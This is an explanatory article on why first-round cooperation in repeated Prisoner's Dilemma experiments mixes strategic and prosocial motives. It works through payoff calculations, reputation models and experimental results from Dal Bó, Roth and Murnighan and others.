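# Why first-round choices in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma do not measure prosocial motives alone

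## What is a first-round choice, and why do researchers use it to measure cooperation?

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting always earns the individual more, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same pair plays round after round. The first-round choice is a player's move in the opening round with a new partner, before either has seen the other act. Economists, psychologists and medical researchers record it in experiments, and some use it to measure how cooperative a person is.

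Two players can make the same first-round choice for different reasons. Suppose Maria and Tom each cooperate in the first round of a ten-round game with a stranger. Maria dislikes taking money at the stranger's expense and would cooperate even if she would never meet the stranger again. Tom wants to earn as much as he can. He expects that if he defects in round one, his partner will defect from then on, and he would lose more from nine rounds of mutual defection than he would gain by defecting first. Maria has a prosocial motive, meaning a reason to cooperate that remains even when there are no future rounds. Tom's cooperation is strategic, meaning he cooperates only to influence what his partner does later. The experimenter records the same choice for both and counts both as first-round cooperators.

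Studies of helping face the same difficulty. *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity* describes an experiment in which participants could help either a player who might return the favour later or one who clearly could not. The researchers measured strategic helping by subtracting the rate of helping in the second case from the rate in the first. A first-round choice in a repeated game, taken alone, provides no such comparison, so it cannot show how much of the cooperation is strategic.

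### The game and its three versions

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Albert W. Tucker named it after a story about two arrested criminals, each of whom can betray the other. The game has four possible payoffs. T, the temptation, goes to a player who defects while the partner cooperates, and S goes to a player who cooperates while the partner defects. R is the reward each player gets for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment each gets for mutual defection. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. Mantas, Pehlivanidis and colleagues (2022), in *Factors of influence in prisoner's dilemma task*, reviewed 228 medical articles and found that the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 were among the most common. Each cell of the table gives the player's own payoff first.

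| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 (R, R) | 0, 3 (S, T) |
| **Player defects** | 3, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

*Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex regulates default prosociality preference* describes an experiment that produces the same payoffs through gifts. Each player received a sum of money and chose whether to give it to the other, and the experimenter doubled whatever was given. If the original sum counts as 1, two givers end with 2 each, two keepers end with 1 each, and a keeper paired with a giver ends with 3 while the giver has nothing.

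A player who cares only about money should defect if the game ends after one round. Defecting pays 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. For repeated play, researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, where R is each player's payoff when both cooperate, and T and S are the payoffs to the defector and the cooperator when only one defects. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, explain that this condition prevents players from earning more by taking turns defecting. Here, taking turns would earn each player an average of 1.5 a round, less than the 2 from steady cooperation.

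A one-shot game is a single round with a partner the player will not meet again. Experimenters often have people play several of these with different partners, and must then keep each game from influencing the next. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó paired participants so that no two met twice and nobody's decision could affect the people they would meet later, and he told the participants this.

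A finitely repeated game lasts for a number of rounds that both players know in advance. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so in the standard theory selfish players defect then. That leaves them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An indefinitely repeated game has no known last round. After each round, another follows with a fixed probability, called the continuation probability and written δ. If δ is 3/4, a game lasts four rounds on average (the expected length is 1/(1 − δ)), but after each round the chance of another is still 3/4. Whether the prospect of further rounds is enough to make a selfish player cooperate depends on whether δ reaches a critical value, δ*, which the payoffs determine. Economists often call these games infinitely repeated, after the theory they use to analyse them, although every game in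 a laboratory ends.

Many experiments fit neither description. In *(Re)building Cooperation*, Guennouni, Dupret and colleagues (2026) had participants play seven rounds and told them that they would keep the same partner throughout, but not how many rounds there would be. Hiding the number keeps people from planning a last-round defection, but it also means the experimenter doesn't know how many more rounds each player expects. Dal Bó raises this objection against all such designs. Most medical studies neither hide the number of rounds nor leave the ending to chance. In the review by Mantas and colleagues, researchers did one or the other in only 28 experiments, and the median game ran for 20 rounds.

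A player in a repeated game needs a strategy, a full plan for what to do after every possible history of play. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects in every later round. If the partner defects only in round three, a tit-for-tat player defects in round four and cooperates again in round five, while a grim trigger player defects from round four on. Before round four, an observer could not tell these two players from each other or from one who would cooperate whatever happened.

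### Motives that remain when there is no future

Economists also call prosocial motives social preferences. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2023) define them as a willingness to give up money or other resources to help or hurt others, for the sake of fairness or a larger joint payoff. An altruist values what the other person gets. Someone averse to inequality dislikes having either less or more than the other person. Reciprocity means rewarding kind treatment and punishing unkind treatment, and guilt aversion is a dislike of letting down another person's expectations. People may also cooperate to protect their self-image or how others see them.

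Fehr and Charness use a simple formula to express the first two motives precisely. A player's utility is a weighted average of the two players' payoffs, with the partner's payoff weighted by β when the player is ahead or level and by α when the player is behind. A selfish player has α = β = 0. With the payoffs in the table, if the partner cooperates, cooperating gives a utility of 2 and defecting gives 3(1 − β), so the player prefers to cooperate when β is above 1/3. If the partner defects, cooperating gives 3α and defecting gives 1, so the player prefers to cooperate only when α is above 1/3.

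An altruist with both weights above 1/3 therefore cooperates in every case. An inequality-averse player has a negative α, because they dislike gains to a partner who is already ahead, and so always defects against a defector. If that player's β is above 1/3, they still cooperate with a cooperator. Such a player is a conditional cooperator, someone who prefers to cooperate if the other player does and to defect if the other defects, even in a one-shot game. Fehr and Charness report a meta-analysis of 41 articles by Nunnari and Pozzi, in which the average β was 0.337 and the average α was −0.434. With these payoffs, a person with the average β would be almost indifferent between exploiting a cooperator and cooperating with one. Individuals differ widely, however, so we can infer little from the average about how many people fall on each side of 1/3.

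Conditional cooperators make any simultaneous choice harder to interpret, because they have to guess what their partner will do. On the payoffs above, a player with β = 0.6 and α = −0.4 prefers to cooperate only if she thinks the probability that her partner will cooperate is above about 73 per cent. A more pessimistic player with the same preferences defects. So a first-round defection can come from someone who cares about fairness, just as first-round cooperation can come from Tom.

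With the strategy method, players don't have to guess what the other player will do. The experimenter asks what they would do in each possible situation, then carries out their answer for the one that arises. In the gift experiment, participants in one condition said whether they would give if the other player gave, and whether they would give if the other player declined. Those who would give in both cases are unconditional cooperators, those who would give only if the other player gave are conditional cooperators, and those who would give in neither case always keep the money. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used a variant of the method in a one-shot public goods game, where group members choose how much to pay into a common project that benefits them all. They classed 50 per cent of participants as conditional cooperators and about a third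 as free riders, who contribute nothing whatever the others do.

People like these also give Tom good reason to be cautious. A partner who values reciprocity will punish a defection even when doing so lowers their own payoff, and Fehr and Charness point out that fair-minded players can lead selfish ones to act as if they were fair-minded too.

### The case for the first round

How often a person cooperates over a whole game depends heavily on the partner, which is a problem for researchers who want to use that count as a single measure of the person's cooperativeness. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates ten times with a partner who always cooperates but only once with a partner who always defects, even though the player uses the same strategy and makes the same first move in both games.

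Real players do respond to their partners in this way. Neto, Antunes and colleagues (2020), in *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies*, analysed 608 sessions of 30 rounds each, played by 304 volunteers who had inhaled one of two hormones or a placebo. For each session, they identified which of four strategies made the observed choices most likely. Tit-for-tat fitted best in nearly half the sessions, and a more patient version, which defects only after the partner defects twice in a row, fitted best in about 18 per cent. Unconditional cooperation fitted best in 23 per cent and unconditional defection in 9 per cent. The exact shares deserve some caution because the procedure had to assign every session to one of the four strategies. But in about two-thirds of sessions, the best-fitting strategy was one that reacts to the partner, and for such players an average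 over 30 rounds reflects the partner's behaviour as well as their own.

This dependence is one of two reasons Dal Bó and Fréchette give for focusing on round one when they pool data from many experiments. The other is that games with a random ending differ in length, which makes averages over all rounds hard to compare, but every game has a first round. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, also treat first-round cooperation as a sign that a player is following a fundamentally cooperative strategy.

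A first-round choice narrows down the strategies a player could be using but leaves many possible. Opening with defection rules out tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and opening with cooperation rules out unconditional defection. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that in finitely repeated games, players come to cooperate conditionally up to some threshold round and defect after it. A player with such a plan makes the same first-round choice as one who intends to cooperate to the end.

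Psychologists sometimes treat the opening move as a trait of the person. In *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bland, Roiser and colleagues, 2017), 200 healthy volunteers played nine rounds against each of three computer opponents. In every round, the volunteer and the computer built up a pot of money, then each chose to split or steal it. The researchers examined the first round to explore "the propensity to be cooperative from the outset", and found that 28 per cent of the volunteers stole.

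The choices of the other 72 per cent are weak evidence that they cared about their partner's earnings. The volunteers knew they were playing against a computer, though Bland and colleagues argue that people treat such an opponent much like a human one. The payoffs also made splitting unusually safe, because a player whose opponent stole got nothing whether they split or stole (P and S were equal). Volunteers' expectations of the computer may have influenced their choices too. Over the whole game, they stole more often when the computer had put in the larger share than when the shares were equal, and Bland and colleagues suggest that they expected it to steal.

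Another experiment shows how quickly the supposed trait can change. In *Better-than-chance prediction of cooperative behaviour from first and second impressions*, raters guessed which players would cooperate, and the researchers scored how well they told "cooperators" from "cheaters". The researchers grouped each player by a single choice. In round one 74.5 per cent of players cooperated, and in round two 53.2 per cent did, so at least a fifth of players changed groups between rounds.

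### The partner's past and the partner's future

Researchers use first-round choices to measure cooperation because the current partner has not yet done anything that could influence the player's choice. But a player who has just played against a defector may open the next game more warily, even if participants are carefully paired.

The first choice can still depend on how a player expects the partner to behave later, because it is part of a strategy chosen with the partner's responses in mind. If Tom learns that the stranger will leave after one round, he defects, while Maria still cooperates. Tom knows no more about the stranger's past than before, but the stranger can no longer retaliate. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* reports that more experimental participants also cooperated at the start of repeated games than at the start of a series of one-shot games, and that the gap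 was widest among those who did well on a test of reasoning. In a game of known length, the first round has the most rounds after it, so a selfish player who fears retaliation has more to lose by defecting then than at any later point.

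## Why would a selfish player open with cooperation?

If neither player knows which round will be the last, the threat of retaliation can be enough to make a selfish player open with cooperation. If both know, she also needs some reason to think her partner might keep cooperating, or might believe that she will.

In all the examples below, two cooperators earn R = 800 points each and two defectors earn P = 350 each. If one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns T = 1000 and the cooperator earns S = 0. *Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) used these payoffs in an experiment with one-shot and ten-round games. Points determined a participant's chance of winning a one-dollar prize, so anyone who wanted the money had reason to maximise expected points, whatever their attitude to risk.

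### When nobody knows which round is the last

Suppose Tom, the selfish player from the earlier example, is in an indefinitely repeated game and knows that his partner uses grim trigger. If he cooperates in every round, he earns 800 in the first. The second round takes place with probability δ, so it adds 800δ to his expected earnings, the third adds 800δ², and so on. The total is 800/(1 − δ). If he defects at once, he earns 1000 in the first round and 350 in every later one, for a total of 1000 + 350δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well when

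800/(1 − δ) ≥ 1000 + 350δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 800 ≥ 1000 − 650δ, so δ must be at least 200/650, or about 0.31. With other payoffs, the same steps give the general formula for the critical continuation probability:

δ* = (T − R)/(T − P).

If δ is 0.5, Tom expects 1600 points from cooperating and 1350 from defecting, so he cooperates. If δ is 0.2, he expects 1000 from cooperating and 1087.5 from defecting, so he defects.

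The formula also describes a simpler decision. Suppose Tom plans to defect at some point and is deciding whether to wait one more round. If he waits, he gives up 200 points now, because he earns 800 instead of 1000. If there is another round, he can defect then and earn 1000 instead of 350, a gain of 650. Waiting is therefore worthwhile when 650δ is at least 200. The chance of another round, δ, never changes, so if waiting is worthwhile once, it is worthwhile every time, and Tom never defects.

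As Dal Bó and Fréchette point out, grim trigger is the harshest punishment available, so if it cannot keep a selfish player cooperating, no milder strategy can. The threat is credible between selfish players because once each expects the other to defect, defecting is the best reply. When δ is above 0.31, both players using grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But both defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however high δ is, so cooperation between selfish players is possible but not certain.

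Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, tested how well people make this calculation. They told participants that their partner was a computer following grim trigger, so participants knew its strategy and had little reason to be kind. With the payoffs in that experiment, δ* was 0.5. University students cooperated in 10 per cent of first rounds when δ was 0.1 and in 76 per cent when it was 0.7. They responded to the prospect of future rounds, but only 2 per cent made the best first move in every game. Those who cooperated when δ was 0.1 had no good strategic reason to do so and no human partner to care about, so some first-round cooperation probably comes from error or habit.

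Prosocial motives lower the critical value. *Patience or Fairness?* (Duffy and Muñoz-García, 2012) shows that a concern for fairness can substitute for patience, so that cooperation survives when players give the future less weight. In the formula from Fehr and Charness, if a player gives weight β to her partner's payoff when she is ahead, exploiting a cooperator is worth only 1000(1 − β) to her, and her critical value becomes (200 − 1000β)/(650 − 1000β). With β = 0.1, it is about 0.18, so she cooperates against grim trigger when δ is 0.25. She does so only because she both cares about her partner and faces retaliation. In a one-shot game she would defect even if she were certain that her partner would cooperate, and a selfish player would defect against grim trigger at the same δ.

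### When both players know the last round

The argument for defecting from the start of a finitely repeated game requires each player to be certain that the other is selfish, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt can be enough to restore cooperation.

Suppose Tom is selfish, but his partner Lena thinks there is a small chance that he always plays tit-for-tat. If he defects after she has cooperated, she learns that he is selfish, because a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated. Both players then defect until the end. If he cooperates instead, Lena still cannot tell which kind of player he is, and she has a reason to keep cooperating. By defecting, Tom can earn at most 650 points more than he would from mutual defection, and only once. Mutual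 cooperation earns him 450 more than mutual defection in every round.

Kreps and colleagues prove that a selfish player in Tom's position will imitate tit-for-tat as long as enough rounds remain. With the payoffs used here, enough means more than 6/q + 2, where q is the probability that Lena assigns to tit-for-tat. Tom therefore cooperates in the first round of any game longer than 62 rounds if q is 10 per cent, or longer than 122 rounds if q is 5 per cent. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are not tight, so cooperation may also begin in much shorter games.

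Even if Lena knows that Tom is selfish, he has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. She has a reason to act as if he had succeeded, because she also earns more while they both cooperate. Two selfish players can therefore open with cooperation even when one knows that the other is selfish.

Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each think there is a small chance that the other is a conditional cooperator. In one equilibrium, both cooperate until the last few rounds. This requires both players to be in doubt. If everyone knows that one player is selfish, everyone knows he will defect in the last round, so even a conditional cooperator will defect against him in that round. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Even when both are in doubt, there are other equilibria without lasting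 cooperation, so it is worth starting to cooperate only if each player expects the other to do so.

In *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences*, Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013) find similar behaviour in a model where one player may be averse to inequality. A player who doesn't care about fairness cooperates at first to appear to care about it.

### A two-round example

Suppose a share r of players are conditional cooperators. They cooperate in round one, and cooperate again in round two if their partner cooperated in round one. Everyone else is selfish and defects in round two. Players cannot tell which type their partner is.

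Imagine a selfish player who expects everyone to cooperate in round one. If she cooperates too, she earns 800. She then defects in round two, earning 1000 if her partner is a conditional cooperator and 350 if not. Her expected total is

800 + 1000r + 350(1 − r) = 1150 + 650r.

If she defects in round one, she earns 1000. Every partner then defects in round two, so she earns another 350, for a total of 1350. Cooperating first is at least as good when 1150 + 650r ≥ 1350, or when r is at least 200/650, about 31 per cent.

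This is (T − R)/(T − P), the same fraction as δ*. In both cases the player gives up 200 points now for a chance to gain 650 in the next round. In the indefinitely repeated game, the player doesn't know whether there will be a next round, whereas here the next round is certain but the player doesn't know whether the partner is a conditional cooperator.

Now suppose that r is 35 per cent. A selfish player expects 1377.5 points if she cooperates first and 1350 if she defects, so she cooperates. The conditional cooperators also cooperate, so the first-round cooperation rate is 100 per cent. In round two the rate drops to 35 per cent. An experimenter who took the first-round rate as the share of prosocial people would overestimate that share almost threefold.

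The error could be even larger, because selfish players act on the share of conditional cooperators they believe exists. If everyone were selfish but believed that 35 per cent of players were conditional cooperators, everyone would still cooperate in round one. In Cooper and colleagues' description of the reputation theory, all players are selfish but believe that some of their opponents are altruists.

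Suppose r is still 35 per cent, but each selfish player now expects the other selfish players to defect in round one. If she cooperates first, she expects 0.35 × 1800 + 0.65 × 350 = 857.5 points over the two rounds. If she defects in both rounds, she expects 0.35 × 1350 + 0.65 × 700 = 927.5. All the selfish players therefore defect, and only the conditional cooperators open with cooperation. With the same people, motives and payoffs, the first-round cooperation rate can be 100 per cent or 35 per cent, depending on what selfish players expect of each other.

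Selfish players have more reason to open with cooperation in longer games. Cooper and colleagues work out when defecting in every round is a selfish player's best choice, given that other selfish players do so. With these payoffs and N rounds, the share of conditional cooperators must be no more than 350/(350 + 450(N − 1)), which is about 44 per cent for two rounds and 8 per cent for ten. In a ten-round game, a selfish player who cooperates with a conditional cooperator can get nine rounds of mutual cooperation before defecting in the last, which makes it worth risking a loss of 350 in round one.

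Cooperation can also fade gradually. In one kind of equilibrium, selfish players cooperate with some probability in each round, so those still cooperating are increasingly likely to be conditional cooperators. If 10 per cent of players are conditional cooperators and half of the selfish players cooperate in round one, a player who sees her partner cooperate should raise her estimate of the chance that he is a conditional cooperator from 10 to 18 per cent. For a ten-round game with these payoffs, Cooper and colleagues calculate an equilibrium in which almost 70 per cent of players cooperate in round one and fewer than 10 per cent by round five.

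This argument depends on prosocial players being willing to retaliate. If the 35 per cent in the two-round example cooperated whatever their partners did, a selfish player would earn more by defecting in both rounds.

### How repetition changes prosocial players

Both selfish and prosocial players can have reasons to cooperate more when a game is repeated, so a researcher can't reliably measure strategic cooperation by subtracting the cooperation rate in one-shot games from the rate in repeated games.

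Cooper and colleagues represent a prosocial motive as a "warm glow", a bonus that a player receives for cooperating, whatever the partner does. Call the bonus w and measure it in points. Suppose a player in a one-shot game expects a share p of others to cooperate. Cooperating gives her 800p + w on average, and defecting gives her 1000p + 350(1 − p). She cooperates when

w ≥ 350 − 150p.

A player needs a bonus of 350 to cooperate if she expects nobody else to, and 200 if she expects everyone to. With a bonus above 350, she cooperates whatever she expects, as Maria did in the earlier example. Someone with a bonus between 200 and 350 is a conditional cooperator. Someone below 200 always defects, including people who get some satisfaction from cooperating, but not enough to make up for the points they would lose.

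The conditional cooperators in the two-round example must have bonuses within a fairly narrow range. If everyone cooperates in round one, conditional cooperators learn nothing about their partners and still expect only 35 per cent to cooperate in round two. To cooperate in that round themselves, they need a bonus of at least 350 − 150 × 0.35 = 297.5. The bonus must also be below 350, or they would not punish a partner who defected.

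An example from Cooper and colleagues, with specific bonuses filled in, shows how repetition affects prosocial players. One player in eight has a large bonus of 340 points, one in eight has a smaller bonus of 250, and the rest are selfish. In a one-shot game, only those with the large bonus cooperate. Priya, who has a bonus of 250, would defect even if every other prosocial player cooperated, because p would then be one quarter and she would need a bonus of 312.5.

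If they play twice, Priya can cooperate in round one and then continue only if her partner cooperated too. Given her bonus, cooperating in round one leaves her 62.5 points worse off on average than defecting would. But if her partner is prosocial, which has a one-in-four chance, they cooperate again in round two and she gets 800 + 250 = 1050, instead of the 350 she would have got after defecting in round one. A one-in-four chance of gaining 700 is worth 175 points on average, which is more than 62.5, so she cooperates. If her partner is selfish, she defects in round two and loses nothing further.

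The first-round cooperation rate has doubled from 12.5 to 25 per cent, although every selfish player still defects in both rounds. A researcher who subtracted the one-shot rate from the first-round rate would count Priya as a strategic cooperator. She does need a second round to make cooperation worthwhile, but without her bonus she would have defected like the selfish players. In the two-round game any bonus above 200 is enough, because that is what a player needs to keep cooperating with someone who has shown they will cooperate.

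Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, reach a similar conclusion from a more general model of a game played twice. A player who cooperates in the first round makes her partner think she is more likely to cooperate in the second, which makes the partner more likely to cooperate too. In their model, first-round cooperation becomes more common as more of a fixed total stake is moved from the first round to the second, because the player has less to lose immediately and more to gain later. A researcher could therefore raise the first-round cooperation rate by changing how the stakes are divided, without recruiting more prosocial people.

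These calculations also depend on the form of the prosocial motive. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combines the reputation model with altruism, a sense of duty and a preference for efficiency. People with a sense of duty get a bonus whenever they cooperate, as in the warm-glow model, while efficiency-seekers get one only if both players cooperate. Chakraborty fitted these models to students' choices in five-round games and classed 36 to 45 per cent of the students as efficiency-seekers, but only 1 to 4 per cent as motivated by duty. The warm-glow model simplifies the arithmetic but may not describe many people well.

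The difference matters most when a player expects little cooperation. With the payoffs used here, an efficiency-seeker in a one-shot game needs a bonus of 200 + 350(1 − p)/p to cooperate, where p is the probability she assigns to her partner cooperating. If she is sure her partner will cooperate, she needs 200, the same as a warm-glow player. If she expects only a quarter of others to cooperate, she needs 1250, because three times out of four she would lose 350 points and get no bonus.

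### Strategic risk

Strategic risk is the loss a player faces by cooperating when she is unsure whether her partner will. It affects selfish and prosocial players alike. The formula for δ* omits this risk because it assumes that the partner is certain to use grim trigger, so it does not include S, the payoff to a cooperator whose partner defects.

Suppose Tom is in an indefinitely repeated game with δ = 0.5 and thinks his partner either uses grim trigger or always defects. Compared with always defecting, using grim trigger would earn him 250 more points against a grim trigger player and 350 fewer against someone who always defects. He should cooperate only if he thinks the probability that his partner uses grim trigger is at least 350/600, or about 58 per cent. If δ is 0.75, the threshold falls to 23 per cent, because mutual cooperation would last longer on average while the possible loss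 in round one stays the same.

Dal Bó and Fréchette call cooperation risk dominant when grim trigger does better than always defect against a partner who is equally likely to use either strategy. With these payoffs, cooperation is risk dominant only if δ is at least 0.55, well above the δ* of 0.31. Between those values, two selfish players could sustain cooperation, but a player who thought the partner was equally likely to use either strategy would open with defection.

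Conditional cooperators face the same problem, even in a one-shot game. Andreoni and Samuelson give each player a threshold, and the player prefers to cooperate if the probability that their partner will cooperate is above it. In one distribution that fits their assumptions, a quarter of players always prefer to cooperate in a one-shot game, a quarter always prefer to defect, and the thresholds of the other half are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. In equilibrium, everyone with a threshold below 50 per cent cooperates, which is half of all players. Half of the conditional cooperators defect, although each would cooperate with a partner who was certain to cooperate.

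In one example from *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (Dijkstra and van Assen, 2016), three-quarters of players would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one, but only half cooperate in a one-shot game. Dijkstra and van Assen call this the assurance problem. Repetition can help, because players can learn about their partners in round one and because some people who would defect in a one-shot game have a reason to cooperate at first. But in the two-round equilibrium calculated for this example, fewer people open with cooperation than in the one-shot game.

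Strategic risk can even make a selfish player look more prosocial than someone who cares about cooperating. In the earlier game with δ = 0.5, suppose Tom thinks 60 per cent of possible partners use grim trigger and the rest always defect. He needs at least 58 per cent to use grim trigger, so he cooperates. Priya needs only about 12 per cent because of her bonus, but she has had bad experiences with strangers and thinks the share is 10 per cent, so she defects. An experimenter who used the first round to measure prosocial motives would rank Tom above Priya.

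Kartal and Müller (2018), in *A New Approach to the Analysis of Cooperation*, attribute strategic risk to players not knowing how much their partners like to cooperate. If Priya knew her partner would cooperate, she would cooperate too, without any change in her motives.

Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, raise the related problem that a player who cooperates until the last round and then defects may be selfish, or may be a conditional cooperator who expects others to stop cooperating when the game is about to end. The table gives examples of different players who make the same first move with the payoffs used here. Warm-glow bonuses are in points.

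| First move | Player | Belief | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Selfish | The partner uses grim trigger | Indefinite, with δ of at least 0.31 |
| Cooperate | Selfish | 35% of players are conditional cooperators, and selfish players also open with cooperation | Two rounds |
| Cooperate | Selfish | The partner sees a 10% chance that this player always uses tit-for-tat | More than 62 rounds |
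| Cooperate | Bonus of 250 | A quarter of players will cooperate and keep cooperating if the partner does | Two rounds |
| Cooperate | Bonus of 300 | At least a third of players will cooperate | One round |
| Cooperate | Bonus above 350 | Any | One round |
| Defect | Selfish | Any | One round |
| Defect | Selfish | 35% of players are conditional cooperators, but selfish players open with defection | Two rounds |
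| Defect | Bonus of 250 | Half of players will cooperate | One round |
| Defect | Bonus of 250 | 10% of players use grim trigger and the rest always defect | Indefinite, with δ of 0.5 |

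## Does the first move change when later punishment becomes possible?

More people cooperate in the first round when their partner could punish a defection later. The first experiments to vary the chance of another round left it unclear whether this happens, but experiments since 2005 have found a large effect.

### Early experiments

Roth and Murnighan (1978), in *Equilibrium Behavior and Repeated Play of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, introduced the method of letting chance decide when a game ends. Of their 121 participants, 19 per cent cooperated in the first round when the probability of another round was 0.105, 30 per cent when it was 0.5 and 36 per cent when it was 0.895. Murnighan and Roth (1983), in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, repeated the comparison with 252 participants and 12 versions of the game. First-round cooperation rose from 18 per cent at the lowest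 probability to 37 per cent at the middle one, then fell to 29 per cent at the highest.

The design of both experiments makes these numbers hard to interpret, and Roth himself later called the results "equivocal". Participants played against the experimenter, who followed tit-for-tat or grim trigger without telling them. Roth and Murnighan wanted everyone to face the same behaviour, but Dal Bó objects that participants could learn from the experimenter's past moves and change their later choices. Participants also did not earn money in proportion to their points, and in the 1978 experiment the best player won a prize. Dal Bó argues that such payments create a constant-sum game, in which one player's gain is another's loss, so mutual cooperation no longer makes everyone better off. Each person also played only one repeated game at each continuation probability and had little chance to learn.

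The two experiments also differed in what participants believed about their partner. Duffy and colleagues point out that the 1978 participants knew their opponent was programmed, while those in 1983 thought they were meeting a different person in each session. At the lowest continuation probability, almost the same share of participants cooperated in both experiments. The comparison is only weak evidence because the payoffs were different, but it gives no sign that believing in a human partner made people much more cooperative.

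### Separating the future from the length of the game

Dal Bó set out to remove these problems. In his experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played against each other and earned a dollar for every 200 points. In half the sessions the payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. In the other half, R was 75 and P was 45, with T and S unchanged.

Dal Bó's rotation between a red group and a blue group prevented contagion, where a player's defection spreads through later partners and comes back to that player. Without the rotation, Anna might defect against Ben, Ben might then defect against Carl, and Carl might later defect against Anna. If Anna foresaw this, she would have a selfish reason to cooperate with Ben even in a one-shot game.

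In half the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the game continued. The continuation probability was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, which gives an expected length of one, two or four rounds. A higher probability makes later punishment possible, but it also makes games longer on average, and people might cooperate more just because the game is longer. To separate these effects, Dal Bó had participants in the other sessions play games of exactly one, two or four rounds and told them the length in advance.

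The table shows the share of first-round choices that were cooperative. It excludes the first three games in each condition, when participants were still learning.

| Expected number of rounds | Chance decides when the game ends | Players know the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% (δ = 0) | 10.3% |
| 2 | 30.9% (δ = 1/2) | 13.3% |
| 4 | 46.2% (δ = 3/4) | 34.6% |

These figures differ from the experiment's better-known results (9 per cent cooperation in one-shot games and 38 per cent at δ = 3/4) because those results are averages over all rounds. Cooperation at δ = 3/4 declined after the first round, partly because players punished partners who had defected.

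Each participant in the dice sessions played at all three values of δ, and half the sessions ran them in reverse order, so the rise from 9 to 46 per cent cannot come from more cooperative people playing the longer games. Length alone cannot explain the rise either, because with four expected rounds, first-round cooperation was about 12 percentage points higher when nobody knew which round would be the last than when players knew. In a separate test of whether people overestimate how long such games last, 93 per cent of participants gave the correct expected length or a lower one.

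Future rounds still affected players' choices when they knew which round was the last. They opened with cooperation in 35 per cent of four-round games, over three times the one-shot rate. This fits the reputation theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates early to keep a partner cooperating. The theory can also explain why adding only a second round made so little difference. By the earlier two-round calculation, a selfish player gains by cooperating first only if at least 54 per cent of players are conditional cooperators with Dal Bó's first set of payoffs, or 45 per cent with his second. Only 7 per cent of choices in the second round of two-round games were cooperative, so a selfish player had little reason to expect that many conditional cooperators.

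The two sets of payoffs also allow a more exact test of the theory. Two selfish players can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability δ is at least 0.54 with the first set or 0.45 with the second, so at δ = 1/2 they can do so only with the second. At this δ, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of all rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. The difference is unlikely to reflect a greater taste for cooperation among the people who played with the second set, because mutual cooperation in one-shot games was rare with both sets and slightly rarer with the second.

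Economics students cooperated less than others in one-shot games and games of known length, but not significantly less in indefinitely repeated games. If the groups differ in how much they care about their partners, the prospect of retaliation may hide that difference.

### How experience changes the opening move

In Dal Bó's dice sessions, 26 per cent of participants cooperated in their first one-shot game and 5 per cent in their tenth. Cooperation could have fallen without any change in participants' concern for other people. Some may have learned that defecting pays more, and others may have been conditional cooperators who stopped expecting cooperation after meeting several defectors.

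Earlier games affected choices even when the continuation probability (δ) stayed the same. At δ = 1/2, participants cooperated 15 per cent of the time after one-shot games, where cooperation was rare, but 38 per cent after games with δ = 3/4. Dal Bó suggests that they used the earlier games to judge how much cooperation to expect. A researcher who measured prosocial motives by cooperation at δ = 1/2 could get very different results by changing only the order of the games.

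Experience also helps explain why the early experiments found so little effect. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers and estimated how first-round cooperation depends on δ, the payoffs and the number of games already played. They then applied these estimates to the payoffs that Roth and Murnighan used in 1978.

| First-round cooperation | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
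|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's result | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for a player's 1st game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for the 7th game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate for the 15th game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In the first game, moving from the lowest δ to the highest raises estimated cooperation by about 14 percentage points, close to the 17 that Roth and Murnighan found. By the fifteenth game, the difference is 61 points. The estimates in the last row are less certain because fewer than half of the participants played that many games, and some experiments ended sooner.

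Many psychological and medical studies have each person play only one repeated game. These estimates suggest that such players would respond only weakly to the continuation probability. That does not necessarily make their first moves a purer measure of prosocial motives, because a beginner may not yet understand how the game rewards each strategy, or may follow a habit from ordinary life. Dal Bó points out that people rarely face a situation with a definite last encounter, and learn early in life that what they do today affects how others treat them later. Someone who cooperates in their first one-shot game may be following a rule they learned in situations where others could retaliate.

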